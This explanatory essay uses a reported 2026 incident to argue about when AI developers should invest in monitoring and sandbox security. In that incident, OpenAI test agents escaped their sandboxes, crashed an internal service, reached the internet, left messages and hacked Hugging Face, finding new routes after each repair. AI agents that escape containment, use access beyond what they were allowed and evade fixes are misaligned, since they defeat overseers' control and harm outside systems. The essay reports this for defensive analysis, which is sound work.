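The case for letting incidents guide spending is strong when threats are hard to see. Experts had spent years debating, often on the basis of artificial tests, whether AI systems would take harmful actions that nobody had requested. The July breach involved real servers and left detailed records. According to The Stack, OpenAI had predicted an attack of this kind, but it evidently still did not monitor every test.

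An example with invented numbers shows why one event can justify a large change. Suppose monitoring costs a company $20 million a year and stops half of all breaches, and each breach costs $400 million. The monitoring is worth buying if the chance of a breach is above 10% a year. The company thinks there is an 80% chance that its sandboxes are good, with a 2% yearly risk of a breach, and a 20% chance that they are poor, with a 30% risk. The average risk is 7.6%, so it does not buy the monitoring. If a breach then happens within a year, the probability that the sandboxes are poor rises to 79% and the average risk rises to 24%, which is above the 10% threshold, so the company should now buy the monitoring.

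The estimate changes so much because the company had two competing explanations that gave very different odds of a breach. OpenAI's technical report describes the July events as an outlier that depended on a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. If so, the breach should change the estimate less. But AISI's incident came in the same month with a different model and no sandbox to escape. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The general problem therefore seems fairly common, even if the details of the July breach were unusual.

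Developers can also test new safeguards on recorded incidents. When OpenAI replayed the July activity, its expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used its knowledge of the breach to improve the monitors, an advantage it would not have against a new kind of attack. September provided a fairer test, which the monitoring passed but the automatic stop failed.

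Defenders who learn from incidents risk preparing only for the last failure, as OpenAI's response in early July shows. After the agents' activity crashed the internal service on 4 July, staff blocked a known route to greater access, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. By 8 July the agents had found another way to the internet and were leaving messages again. The September escape used yet another route, after two months of much broader repairs. Monitoring helped in both cases because it did not depend on knowing the route in advance, which is a reason to favour general measures over repairs to a particular flaw. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

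An incident can also draw attention away from dangers that have not produced one. The breach is good evidence about sandboxes but provides very little evidence about whether a terrorist group wants to make a virus. If OpenAI put off work on weight security to add monitoring, it could end up less safe overall, even if the monitoring was worthwhile. Some of the new measures, including tighter access to the weights, help with both kinds of danger, but a company would have to check whether each measure does.

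Waiting for an incident makes most sense when the damage can be repaired. Hugging Face could replace its passwords, and OpenAI could rebuild its servers. Stolen model weights or an epidemic could not be reversed, so a developer has to protect against them before the first incident. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* that experts called the breach a wake-up call and warned that more concerning behaviour might follow.

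Smaller failures can sometimes give an earlier warning. An agent left its first message on the internal service on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. OpenAI now investigates failed safeguards even when they cause no harm, and any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure. This should reveal more near misses, but OpenAI would have nothing to investigate if a thief copied the weights without setting off an alarm.
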